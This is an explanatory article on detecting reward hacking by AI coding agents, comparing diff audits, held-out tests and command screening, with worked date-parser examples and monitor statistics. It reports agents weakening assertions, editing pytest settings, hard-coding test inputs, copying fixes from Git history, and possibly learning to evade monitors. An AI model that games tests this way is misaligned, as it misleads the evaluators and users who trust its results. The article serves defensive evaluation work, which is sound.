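# Judging coding agents by their final repository state: diff audits, held-out tests and environment checks compared with command screening

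## What is a final-state check, and what is it meant to catch?

A final-state check is a way of judging an AI coding agent's work using only the files and environment that exist when the agent stops, without the history of how they came about. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands to carry out software tasks, such as fixing a reported bug. To check the final state, a reviewer can, for example, read the lines that changed (a diff audit), run tests on the result (a test run), or confirm that the machinery for running the tests is still intact (an integrity check).

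The main alternative is command screening, in which fixed rules or a second model review the agent's commands and flag suspicious runs. Developers train and rank coding agents largely by automatic tests, and both methods are meant to catch agents that pass a test without doing the task behind it. Researchers call this behavior reward hacking, after the numerical reward a model earns for success in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

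### What a coding agent works on

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) separates a coding agent into a trained model, which only takes in and returns text, and an ordinary program around it, often called a scaffold. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools. If the reply requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. The loop ends when a reply requests no tool. The trajectory is the full record of commands, outputs and edits, along with any written reasoning the scaffold kept.

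Suppose a small Python library has a function that turns text into dates. According to its documentation, the day comes first, so "03/04/2025" should give 3 April. The code reads the first number as the month and returns 4 March.

```python
def parse_date(text):
    month, day, year = text.split("/")
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

An agent receives a user's bug report together with the repository, which is the project's folder plus its recorded history. Git, the usual program for keeping that history, stores it as commits, each a snapshot of the whole repository with an author, a message and a link to the commit before it. According to Git's own glossary, *gitglossary(7)*, Git stores states, not changes. It produces a diff on request by comparing two snapshots, marking removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. The repository diff compares what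 the agent received with what it left, so it doesn't show anything the agent did and then undid.

A unit test is a short piece of code that calls a function with a known input and compares the result with the right answer. The user who reported the date bug also contributed one:

```python
def test_day_first():
    assert parse_date("03/04/2025") == date(2025, 4, 3)
```

The line that begins with "assert" is the assertion, and the test fails if its two sides differ, as they do now. The agent can read and run this test while working, which makes it a visible test.

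Tests also depend on settings, so an agent can change which tests run, or how they run, without editing any tests. pytest, a common program for running Python tests, reads its settings from a configuration file, usually in the repository's root folder. This file can specify which folders to search for tests and add options to every run. A file named pytest.ini takes precedence over other configuration files, even when it is empty.

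### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench is the benchmark whose scoring procedure many later ones follow. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task goes back to a change that the project's developers had accepted, which resolved a reported issue and also touched the project's tests. Jimenez and colleagues split that change in two. The part that edits test files became the test patch, and the rest became the reference fix, the known correct answer. (A patch is a diff saved as a file, so that a program can apply it to another copy of the code.)

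The agent gets neither part. According to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the agent is given only the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix for each task in a 500-task subset vetted by human annotators.

Once the agent has finished, the test harness, a set of scripts, settings and machine images, runs the tests and reports the score. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* lists five steps: prepare a container (an isolated, reproducible machine set-up), apply the agent's patch, run the tests, grade the outcome and write the report. The grade depends on two lists of tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed on the original code and pass with the reference fix, so they check whether the agent fixed the bug. Pass-to-pass tests already passed on the original code and should still pass, so they check whether the patch broke anything. In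 the date example, a held-out test that "07/11/2025" means 7 November would be fail-to-pass. A test that "05/05/2025" means 5 May would be pass-to-pass, because swapping the day and month gives the same date.

Under the official protocol, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes it, a task is unresolved if even one test on either list fails. Jimenez and colleagues count a missing test as a failure, and a patch scores zero if it will not apply even after an automatic attempt to repair it.

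Harnesses differ in how they treat the agent's own edits to test files. The original procedure installed the hidden tests first and then applied the agent's patch on top of them. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on training a small coding model, describes a stricter procedure in which the harness first discards the agent's changes to any file in the hidden test patch and then installs the hidden tests.

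In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called the 500-task subset increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead for measuring the strongest models. SWE-bench Pro uses the same scoring idea. As OpenAI describes it, a solution must pass new tests for a feature without breaking existing functionality.

All of this scoring is a final-state check. The Qwen Team (2026) point out in *The Verification Horizon* that such tests can show whether a patch passes, but not whether the agent produced it by legitimate engineering.

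### Reward hacking and its three main forms

Reward hacking means getting a high score from a check without doing the task the check was meant to measure. NIST, the US standards agency, explicitly disregards whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule, because a score earned in a way the evaluator didn't intend is misleading in both cases.

An honest mistake can also pass the tests. For example, an agent might repair the day-month order in good faith but break dates written with dashes, and the patch would still pass if no test covers dashes. The Qwen Team treats reward hacking as a special case of such false positives. Ordinary ones come from gaps in the tests, while a hack comes from an agent actively exploiting a shortcut. In the verdicts below, a failed held-out test is therefore evidence of bad code, but not by itself of cheating.

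Grader gaming is reward hacking that alters or exploits the tests, the settings or the scoring code. Examples include deleting an assertion and changing the configuration to stop a failing test from running.

Special-casing leaves the tests unchanged but adds code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem. The code may compare the input's text, but *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) also includes branches that detect an input by its length or by a computed fingerprint. An agent can special-case without opening a test file, and *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) has a separate category for special cases built from a worked example in the task description. Bug reports often contain such an example. Some narrow branches are legitimate.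 A date parser may well need a rule for 29 February, for example, but there is no legitimate reason to give it one for 3 April 2025.

In answer retrieval, the agent finds the reference fix or the hidden tests instead of working out a solution. The source may be the internet, a newer copy of the package or the repository's own history. Gui explains how the last of these comes about. People who build tasks usually copy a project's full repository and reset it to an older commit, and resetting does not delete the later commits. Unless someone removes them, the future fix is still there. (A coarser scheme from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, has only two classes, solution contamination and grader gaming.)

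Researchers also differ over whether a failed hack counts. Kim and colleagues record whether an agent attempted a hack separately from whether the hack was effective, meaning that it could have changed the score. They stress that "effective" is a judgement about what was possible, not an estimate of what the hack caused. If an agent weakens a test file that the harness will overwrite, the hack is attempted but not effective. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts attempts even when the agent later reversed them or the environment blocked them. Readers cannot compare rates across studies without knowing which kind of hack each one counted.

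### Four ways to make the date test pass

The agent with the date bug can satisfy the visible test in at least four ways. It can repair the parser:

```diff
-    month, day, year = text.split("/")
+    day, month, year = text.split("/")
```

It can weaken the assertion, so that any date at all will do:

```diff
-    assert parse_date("03/04/2025") == date(2025, 4, 3)
+    assert parse_date("03/04/2025") is not None
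```

It can hard-code the tested date and leave the faulty line below as it was:

```diff
+    if text == "03/04/2025":
+        return date(2025, 4, 3)
     month, day, year = text.split("/")
```

Or it can find the developers' later fix in the repository's history and copy it. The developers made the obvious change, so the diff is this:

```diff
-    month, day, year = text.split("/")
+    day, month, year = text.split("/")
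```

The table compares the four runs. The held-out test is the one for 7 November, which the harness installs after the agent finishes.

| What the agent did | Commands, besides the edit itself | What the diff contains | Visible test | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the parser | `cat`, `git log`, `git show` on an older commit, `pytest` | One corrected line in the parser | Pass | Pass |
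| Weakened the assertion | `cat`, `pytest` | A looser assertion, no change to the parser | Pass | Fail |
| Hard-coded the date | `cat`, `pytest` | A branch for a single date | Pass | Fail |
| Copied the later fix | `cat`, `git log`, `git show` on a later commit, `pytest` | One corrected line in the parser | Pass | Pass |

Here `cat` prints a file, `git log` lists commits and `git show` prints one of them. A programmer might use all three in routine work. The honest agent ran `git show` on an older commit to find out when the bug appeared, which Kim and colleagues class as ordinary debugging. The copying agent ran the same command on a commit from after the starting point. Kim and colleagues separate the two cases chiefly by the date of the retrieved commit, which the command's name does not reveal. Gui goes further and counts a routine listing of the full history as honest work even if later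 commits turn up in it. A rule that flags every use of `git show` would wrongly flag the agent that repaired the parser, and a rule that ignores the command would miss the copying.

Command names don't help detect the weakened assertion or the hard-coded date, because nearly every legitimate run involves reading a test, editing a file and running pytest. A screen that also checked the text of each edit could catch both, but it would then be doing much of what a diff audit does, one edit at a time.

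The diff immediately shows both the edited test and the hard-coded date. Reading it still takes some judgement, because changing a test is often right. If the old test had wrongly expected 4 March, for example, a good fix would have had to correct it. The held-out test also catches both, but it catches the hard-coded date only because it uses a different date from the example in the bug report.

The weakened assertion also shows why attempts and effects need separate counts. If the repository's own tests decide the score, the hack is effective. If the harness swaps in its own test file, the agent fails the task and the score looks like that of any other failure, but the diff still shows the altered assertion. If the agent had restored the line before stopping, the diff would not show the change, and an auditor following the *OWE-Bench* rule would need the trajectory to count the attempt.

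No final-state check can distinguish a fix the agent worked out from one it copied. The two diffs match character for character, and the copied fix will pass any fair test because it is correct. A model may also reproduce the fix from memory, having seen the project's code in training. Gui counts that as honest because the knowledge was already in the model when the run began. The same corrected line can therefore have at least three origins. A user who only wants dates to parse may not care which it was, but the difference matters a great deal to someone measuring whether the agent can fix bugs, or training it to.

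How much reward hacking, then, do final-state checks catch that command screening misses? And what can they not see, however carefully someone runs them?

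## How well does screening an agent's commands work?

A command screen with fixed rules searches each command for text patterns that often appear in cheating. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time. A screen that uses a second language model costs more, but it can take into account the task and the commands' outputs. Cheating is hard to detect with either screen because it uses much the same commands as honest work.

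### Fixed patterns and honest commands

A simple pattern screen for the date task might contain these rules:

```
git log, git show      may be looking for the developers' later fix
curl                   may be downloading that fix
sed, on a test file    may be weakening a test
```

Here `curl` fetches a web address, and `sed` prints or edits chosen lines of a file.

Each rule targets a real form of cheating. NIST reports that users of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, found agents learning about the future state of a codebase by searching its Git history. NIST also reports that Scale AI, an outside evaluator, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

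But an honest agent could easily set off all three rules. It might search the history for the origin of the bug, use `curl` to download a sample file that the user linked in the bug report, and use `sed` to read twenty lines from the middle of a long test file. Then it might edit that test file to add a test for its own fix, as is normal in software projects.

Patterns also miss things. They match text, so a rule for `curl` won't notice a short Python script that does the same job.

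### What the FrogNano audit found

In September 2026 Kim and colleagues published an audit that shows how often such rules are right. They ran their small coding model, FrogNano, on SWE-bench Verified with an unrestricted shell and open internet access, in repositories whose history still included later commits. Their rules searched the submitted diff, edits to test files and the agent's claims of success as well as its commands and their outputs, so the screen covered more than commands.

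The rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs, or 22%. Language models then judged the flagged runs, and a majority vote of three confirmed 31 as attempted hacks. The screen's precision, meaning the share of its flags that were correct, was therefore 5.7%.

Kim and colleagues deliberately made the rules broad, expecting the judges to reject most of the flags. They attribute the false flags to ordinary debugging with Git, downloads of data linked from a bug report, new regression tests (which guard against a fixed bug coming back) and legitimate special cases in the code. Under the broadest rules, reading the repository's history or downloading anything from a code-hosting site could send a run to the judges but could not count as evidence against it.

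The three judges agreed on 93% of verdicts, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.746 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That is fairly consistent, though models can agree and still be wrong. Besides the commands, the judges received the reference fix, the submitted patch and a list of the test files that the harness would overwrite, so part of their evidence came from the final state. Kim and colleagues also gave them separate rules for telling a weakened test from a legitimate update. Because the judges saw only flagged runs, the audit does not measure how many hacks there were among the other 1,953.

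The reported hacking rates differ. The 31 cases in the appendix are 1.2% of all runs. According to the main text, the rules flagged 21.3% of runs and the judges confirmed 2.5%, but it is unclear whether that means 2.5% of all runs or of the flagged ones. A figure caption puts attempted hacks at 3.07%. Some of the difference may come from the choice of runs, since the appendix covers only the final version of the model and the main text also covers earlier versions. But the rules have low precision with any of these figures. Even dividing the highest hacking rate (3.07%) by the lower share of flagged runs (21.3%) gives a precision of only about 14%.

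A more serious conflict concerns whether any of the hacks worked. According to the main text, the scaffold and infrastructure blocked every attempt, and no solved task owed its success to a hack. That is easy to believe for most of the confirmed attempts, which weakened a test file that the harness then overwrote. But the appendix includes the record of a run that Kim and colleagues call a confirmed effective hack.

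The task in that run came from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Early on, the agent looked up an old commit, which revealed nothing about the fix. Later it requested the developers' change from a code-hosting site and received both the reference fix and the hidden test. The agent then submitted the same fix, with only the wording of a comment changed, and passed. Overwriting test files could not have stopped this, so the statement that the infrastructure blocked everything looks wrong for at least this case.

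The Django run also supports command screening. The diff looks like good work, but the agent's commands include a request for the exact change that the benchmark had taken the task from. A rule can recognise such a request from the task's identifier, and Kim and colleagues count a request that specific as evidence of hacking. A narrow rule like this can be informative, even though a rule that flags every download is nearly useless.

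### Telling past commits from future ones

According to Kim and colleagues, the most common source of false flags was the problem in the date example, where an agent that reads an old commit to trace a bug looks much like one that reads the later fix. The old code may even resemble the reference fix by chance. To call something a leak, the judges needed evidence that the retrieved content was later than the starting commit, concerned the same issue and influenced the submitted patch.

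The best clue is the commit's date. The second best is the form of the command, because a request for a file as it stood just before a named commit is usually an attempt to recover older code. The third is whether the commit appears in a plain `git log`, which lists only the commits leading up to the current one.

Issue numbers are the weakest clue and can mislead. SWE-bench labels its Django tasks with GitHub pull-request numbers, while Django's developers cite numbers from a separate ticket system in their commit messages, so a higher number doesn't mean a later commit.

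All of these clues except the form of the command are in the output or the repository, so a screen that stores only commands can't use them. If it also stores the outputs, a date in them is often enough to settle the question.

### Models that read commands and outputs

A model can read those dates, so in principle it should raise fewer false flags, but early results were discouraging. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR describes two ways it looked for hacks by OpenAI's o3 model. On one set of tasks, its researchers inspected runs with unusually high scores, and on another they had a second model read o3's outputs and report anything suspicious. They found that both methods had a very high false-positive rate. Looking at high scores also missed many attempts, because many attempts had failed.

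AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, revised its own model monitor several times to reduce false positives. It then estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by testing it on examples that people had found by hand. AISI treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. A stricter threshold for flagging a run usually reduces false positives but misses more cheating.

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, measured both missed hacks and false alarms. They collected 3,632 runs in which an agent had got past a task's checks with a hack, and 2,352 honest runs for comparison. The tasks covered system administration, machine learning, software engineering and security. A judge model, GPT-5.4, gave each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the judge caught 82% of the hacks when given the full record,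 including the agent's written reasoning, and 44% when given only the actions and outputs.

The 44% is the better guide to command screening, and it means that more than half of the hacks went undetected. The most common hack in the collection, found in 2,243 of the runs, helps explain why. The agent wrote code that passed the tests but contained no real logic. Creating such a file takes the same commands as creating one with a real solution, so the list of actions reveals little unless the judge also works out what the code does.

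Bercovich and colleagues also report the AUC, which is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen hack a higher score than a randomly chosen honest run. Without the reasoning, the AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, but the loss was much larger at the low false-alarm rates that are practical for screening. The AUC understates this loss because it averages over every possible threshold, including impractical ones that would flag half of all honest work.

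These figures may not carry over exactly to ordinary use. The agents had instructions to look for ways past the checks, so they may have written about their hacks more openly than an agent that cheats unprompted, which would inflate the 82%. The honest runs also have the same average score in both comparisons, which suggests that the judge saw their reasoning both times. A screen that saw no reasoning for any run might need a different threshold and could do better or worse than 44%.

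Comparing several runs of the same task seems to help models detect hacks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 human-verified runs covering 54 categories of hack. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of hacks when it judged runs one at a time and 63% when it compared them in groups. Detection improved with larger groups and also depended on the mix of honest and hacked runs in each group. The models had more difficulty with hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than with ones visible in the form of the code. Side-by-side comparison suits training and benchmarking, where an agent often attempts the same task many times, but it is less useful to someone who asked for one bug fix and got one run.

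Besides knowing whether a run contains a hack, a reviewer needs to find it. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built HackBench, a benchmark with labels on individual commands. It contains 169 hacked runs from machine-learning research tasks. In 41 of them the agent hacked on its own, and in the other 128 the researchers inserted the hack into an honest run so they knew exactly which commands were part of it. The median run has 264 commands and more than a million characters of text, and the median number of hacked commands per run is one.

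On average, the best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found about 73% of the hacked commands (recall), and about 70% of the commands it flagged were hacks (precision). The other seven models did worse on the score that combines the two. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found 69% of the hacked commands, but only 55% of the commands it flagged were hacks. Every run in HackBench contains a hack, so these percentages don't measure how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent.

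Li and colleagues give examples of why monitoring is hard. An agent may report its best checkpoint (a saved version of the model it is training) when the instructions ask for the last one. Or it may change the scoring to keep only the best of several random starts instead of averaging them. Each step looks like ordinary progress, so a monitor can flag it only by checking it against the task's requirements.

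A monitor's detection rate may also fall over time. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, warned in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that models may learn during training to evade their monitors.

### Why most flags are false when cheating is rare

A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low. Whether it is low enough depends on prevalence, the share of all runs that contain a hack. If hacks are rare, there are so many honest runs that even a small fraction of them can outnumber the hacks that the screen catches. The precision is:

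```
                        detection × prevalence
precision = ---------------------------------------------------------
            detection × prevalence + false alarms × (1 − prevalence)
```

The top line is the share of all runs that the screen flags correctly. The bottom line adds the share that it flags wrongly.

Bercovich and colleagues' figures for actions and outputs only are 44% detection and 5% false alarms. If 3% of runs contain a hack, which is close to the highest of the FrogNano rates, correct flags make up 0.44 × 0.03 = 0.0132 of all runs and false flags make up 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.0485. The precision is then 0.0132 ÷ 0.0617, meaning that about 21% of flagged runs contain a hack.

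In a set of 10,000 runs, 300 of which contain a hack, the screen would flag 132 of the hacked runs and miss 168. It would also flag 485 of the 9,700 honest runs. Someone who reviewed all 617 flags would find that nearly four in five were false, and would still miss more than half of the hacks.

Reducing false alarms would improve precision more than improving detection would. With the full record and 82% detection, precision rises to only about 34%, because the 485 false flags remain. With detection still at 44%, half of the flags would be correct if the false-alarm rate fell to about 1.4%, and nine in ten would be correct if it fell to about 0.15%.

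The same arithmetic explains the FrogNano result. If the unflagged runs were honest, the rules flagged about 21% of all honest runs. With 515 false flags and only 31 confirmed hacks, precision was bound to be low.

A screen with low precision can still be useful if a careful second check takes little effort, since reviewing 617 flagged runs is much easier than reviewing all 10,000. But a flag alone is poor grounds for marking a run as cheating or withholding its reward.

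### How common is reward hacking?

The 3% in this example is an assumption, and recent measurements range from below 1% to above 70%. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents in ten categories of work and found overall rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, published rates on December 1 that put the five lowest-scoring models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, between 0.7% and 9.5%. The lowest individual rate in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* is 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

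Three models appear in both sets of results:

| Model | Phan and colleagues, all ten categories | Phan and colleagues, software engineering only | Gray Swan's rate, from Fakti.bg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | 50.9% |

Much of the gap comes from the tasks the agents were given. Phan and colleagues planted bait in most of their environments, such as a log file that points to a colleague's answers, and counted an agent as cheating if it tried to take the bait, even if it gained nothing. They weighted every category equally, so nine-tenths of the overall score comes from categories unrelated to repairing software. In one, agents have to count jigsaw pieces without using code, and another measures how far a model shifts its estimates to please the user.

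In the software category, cheating means looking for the existing reference fix, and rates ranged from 0% to 68% across the nine agents. GPT-6 Sol's rate was 72% overall but 0% in this category. A task counts as cheated if the agent cheats in even one attempt, so these figures are not rates per run.

Small changes to the set-up also greatly affected the results. When Phan and colleagues added a sentence telling the agent to do its own work, GPT-6 Astra's average fell from 47% to 4%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 75% to 80%. When they replaced the developer's scaffold with a general-purpose one, the average for Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, rose from 42% to 97%. In a chess test, they changed one sentence so that the task no longer sounded impossible, and GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 90% to 15%.

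None of these figures measures how often a model cheats in general. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planned. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar, argues that agents meet such opportunities many times a day, so even a low rate adds up to frequent dishonest actions.

The less often a model cheats, the larger the share of a command screen's flags that fall on honest work, so the choice of cheating rate matters to anyone running one. Suppose the screen again catches 44% of hacks with 5% false alarms. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 94% of flags would be correct at Gray Swan's rate, but only about 32% at its rate in the software category. For GPT-6.2 Astra, at a rate of 0.8%, about 7% of flags would be correct.

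## How is a repository diff audited for weakened tests and altered configuration?

An auditor produces the repository diff, sorts the changed files by what they do, and judges each change. The first two steps are mostly mechanical. Judging the changes is harder, mainly because honest programmers also edit tests and settings.

### Fixing the starting point

The comparison has to start from the exact files the agent received, which may differ from the commit named in the task. Kim and colleagues found such a difference in tasks from the documentation generator Sphinx. About 200 of 220 submitted diffs contained identical changes to two build files, setup.py and tox.ini. These changes, which pinned the versions of some dependencies and set options for pytest, were already in the container when the agent started. An auditor who compared the final files with the developers' original commit would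 have suspected tampering with the test settings in almost every run.

The safest baseline is a copy of the whole folder, taken just before the agent starts and stored out of its reach. A plain `git diff` omits anything the agent has already committed, so an agent that commits as it goes can leave an empty diff. Naming the starting commit in the command solves that problem, but Git still compares only the files it tracks. `git status` also lists new files, but not those on the project's ignore list, which usually covers build products and local settings. A new pytest.ini, which takes precedence over the project's other pytest settings, could therefore be missing from the diff. An agent could also change the diff by altering Git's own records, which Kim and colleagues class as tampering. Comparing the saved copy with the final folder, file by file, avoids all of these problems.

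The differences that matter depend on what the harness grades. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent submits a patch, and a file that never enters the patch can't affect the tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the tests run on the final state of the container, so even an ignored file can affect the results.

### Sorting the changed files

Several research groups have published lists of suspicious changes. Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025), in *TDFlow*, gave human reviewers 13 signs to look for. The Qwen Team's list in *The Verification Horizon* separates changes to the tests and expected answers from changes to the machinery that runs them. Combined with the rules that Kim and colleagues wrote for their judges, these lists suggest five classes of file:

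| Kind of file | Changes that need a close look | A common honest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Removed or looser assertions, deleted tests, new skip markers | The task changes the intended behaviour |
| Expected outputs and test data | New stored answers, inputs that no longer trigger the bug | The old data lacked a required field |
| Test settings | Fewer tests selected, longer time limits, automatic retries | The programmer wanted more detailed reports |
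| Build files and dependencies | A different version of a package | The fix needs a newer version |
| Source code | Branches for a tested value, code that runs only during tests, broad exception handlers | The special case is real, such as 29 February |

File names don't always show which of these classes a file belongs to. Django's source code includes testcases.py, which helps Django's users write tests, so a patch to it is a source change. Agents also write throwaway scripts whose names begin with "test_" to reproduce a bug, and Kim and colleagues tell their judges to ignore these scripts. conftest.py is usually stored with the tests, but it can change how pytest finds and runs them, so it belongs with the settings.

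### Telling an updated test from a weakened one

Altered assertions are common in ordinary development. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, studied 114,134 merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted) from 391 Java projects and found signs of a coding agent in 18,375 of the requests. In a typical project, about 14% of modified tests had at least one assertion removed or rewritten, whether or not an agent had taken part. An audit that flagged every such edit would therefore flag about one in seven modified tests.

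Losing every assertion was much rarer, happening to 0.79% of modified tests in the pull requests with agents and 0.49% in the others. A test with no assertions fails only if the code crashes, so this change always deserves a close look. It can still be harmless, because Milanese and colleagues count only assertions in the test itself, so moving them into a shared helper function looks the same as deleting them. The two percentages don't show that agents weaken tests more often than people do, because a few projects accounted for most of the losses. The projects had also accepted all of these changes, so the study may have missed the worst ones.

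Kim and colleagues judge an altered assertion by whether the reference fix would satisfy it. If it would, the agent has adapted the test to the intended behaviour, much as the developers did in their own test patch. The agent has weakened the test if the new assertion accepts different behaviour, so that the reference fix would fail it, or if it no longer checks anything.

One example is sympy-15809, a task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy's functions Min and Max return the smallest and largest of their arguments. At the starting commit, they raised an error when called with no arguments, and an existing test required that error. The reference fix deleted the line that raised the error, so an agent that solved the task correctly had to replace the old assertion, even though that edit would look suspicious to anyone who saw only the test file.

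Kim and colleagues approve the replacement assertion that Min() equals minus infinity. The sign looks like a slip, because minus infinity is the conventional value for the maximum of an empty set, and the minimum is plus infinity. If the reference fix follows that convention, the assertion as printed would fail. An auditor can avoid such slips by running the edited test on the reference fix instead of comparing the two by eye.

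Outside benchmarks there is usually no reference fix. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the AI research group Transluce, judges an edited test without one, by whether it can still distinguish right behaviour from wrong. Adding a field that the test data now need counts as a repair, while deleting the failed assertion counts as gaming. In the date example, correcting "4 March" to "3 April" leaves a test that still rejects every other date, but a test edited to accept any date can no longer detect a wrong one.

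The auditor can check whether an edit weakened a test of the reported bug by running the edited test on the original, faulty code. The weakened date test passes on that code, where a sound test would fail.

Some edits are ambiguous because an agent may misread the bug report, write a wrong fix in good faith and then update an assertion to an equally exact value that matches the fix. Kim and colleagues put about five of their judgements on weakened tests near this boundary between an honest mistake and a hack, a noticeable number given that they confirmed only 31 hacks. They tell their judges to answer "unclear" when the evidence is ambiguous, because they consider a false accusation worse than an abstention.

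A skip marker stops the test program from running a test, and an expected-failure marker stops it from counting a failure. Kim and colleagues treat either as a sign of hacking if the agent adds it to an existing test. Read literally, that rule would also flag some honest work. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describe an agent that planned to skip tests of the web browser qutebrowser on versions of a component where the tested feature didn't work. They warn that reviewers must distinguish test-skipping from legitimate compatibility rules like this one. The auditor should check that the limitation is real and that the test still runs everywhere else.

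New tests can also be worthless. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one new assertion required every threshold to be at most 1 or at least 0. Every number meets that condition because the assertion used "or" where "and" was intended. Kim and colleagues classify such tests as a problem with the agent's reporting rather than as hacks, partly because they may be honest mistakes.

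Changes to expected-output files are easier to overlook. Some tests compare a program's output with a stored copy, known as a snapshot or golden file, so the expected answer can change while the test's code stays the same. If the date library kept a file of parsed dates, regenerating it with the faulty parser would record 4 March as correct. The diff might contain hundreds of machine-written lines, but the auditor still has to check, as with an assertion, whether a correct fix would produce the new answer.

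### Which test edits can change the score?

The harness that Kim and colleagues used restores only the files in the hidden test patch, so a weakened test in any other file can still change the score.

Suppose the date parser's tests are in test_parser.py, and the tests for a calendar that uses the parser are in test_calendar.py. The hidden test patch contains only test_parser.py, so the agent gains nothing by loosening an assertion there. But if the agent's new parser breaks the calendar and the agent loosens an assertion in test_calendar.py to hide the damage, that edit is still there when the harness runs the pass-to-pass tests. A test that should fail now passes, and the agent may get credit for a patch that broke the calendar.

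Kim and colleagues consider edits to unprotected files far more serious than edits the harness will overwrite. Ordinary development usually has no harness to restore files, so every test file is unprotected.

A patch that changes only tests is suspicious if the task was to fix a bug. It usually doesn't raise a benchmark score, because the faulty code still fails the hidden tests. Such patches are routine in other work. Among the pull requests that changed tests in Milanese and colleagues' study, 15% of those involving agents and 17% of the others changed no production code (the code that users run).

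### Settings and dependencies

An edit to a settings file counts as tampering under Kim and colleagues' rules only if it changes which tests run, how the test program collects them, or how assertions behave. Here is an example with one edit of each kind:

```diff
 [pytest]
-testpaths = tests
+testpaths = tests/unit
+addopts = -v
```

The change to "testpaths" makes pytest search a smaller folder by default, which could leave out a failing test. The "-v" option only makes the report more detailed, so the auditor can ignore it.

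pytest can list the tests it would run without running them. An auditor can make this list for the original and final repositories and look for names that have disappeared. The comparison won't reveal automatic retries or longer time limits, both of which the Qwen Team include among signs of tampering, so someone still needs to read the changes. Settings deserve this attention even when the harness restores the tests, because it may leave the settings files as they are.

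Dependency changes are harder to judge by rule. Han and colleagues look for version changes that avoid a failing package or bypass failing behaviour, but upgrading a package can also be the right fix, so the auditor has to check whether the task gives any reason for the change.

Some checks can be turned off from inside the files they examine. The programming language TypeScript, for example, checks that values have the right types before a program runs, but a comment at the top of a file can turn this check off. Transluce found an agent that wrote a loop to add such a comment to files in two folders. The agent said it did this to resolve the errors quickly. This kind of change is easy to see in a diff because the same new line appears in file after file.

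*The Verification Horizon* reports that, in the Qwen Team's automated review of training runs, 8.3% of runs altered the harness or its environment and 3.7% altered tests or expected outputs. These runs solved 41% and 47% of their tasks, respectively, compared with 60% for all runs. The changes may not have caused the lower solve rates, since agents may be more likely to try them when struggling with a hard task.

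The categories are also broad. The Qwen Team's example of test tampering is an agent that created a new test file to reproduce a Django bug, although its instructions said it didn't have to modify the tests. Under Kim and colleagues' rules, a new regression test is normal practice. The 3.7% figure is therefore probably higher than the share of runs in which an agent made a test easier to pass.

### Special cases and exception handlers in source code

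Source code needs an audit even if the agent changed no tests. Kim and colleagues look for branches that send the reported example around the faulty code instead of repairing it. One patch to a matrix calculation switched to a different method for matrices with five or more rows, and the reported example began to fail at exactly five. But a branch for one database system is legitimate if the bug occurs only with that system.

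Han and colleagues' checklist includes source code that reuses values otherwise found only in the tests. An auditor can search for these values automatically, and would find "03/04/2025" in the hard-coded date parser. The search would help little with the matrix patch, because the number five is so common. It would also miss a branch that recognises the test input by its length.

A broad exception handler can also hide a bug. An exception is an error signal that stops a program unless some code handles it. Suppose a user reports that the parser crashes on "3 April 2025". An agent could add a handler that catches every error and returns nothing. The parser would stop crashing but still couldn't read the date. Kim and colleagues flag handlers that suppress the reported error this way, but accept narrow ones that suit the cause, especially if the reference fix contains the same handler.

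A patch that differs from the reference fix isn't necessarily suspicious, because a bug can have several good fixes and a bad fix may be an honest mistake. The auditor has to decide whether the patch repairs the behaviour in general or only makes the reported example pass the check.

Because so much depends on judgement, Han and colleagues had three software engineers review each patch along with its log. A reviewer flagged a patch if it showed any of the 13 signs, and the patch counted as a hack if at least two reviewers flagged it. One sign is production logic that the agent deliberately altered to match a test's expectations. Taken literally, this sign would also flag honest work, since agents in TDFlow receive the tests and are supposed to make the code pass them.

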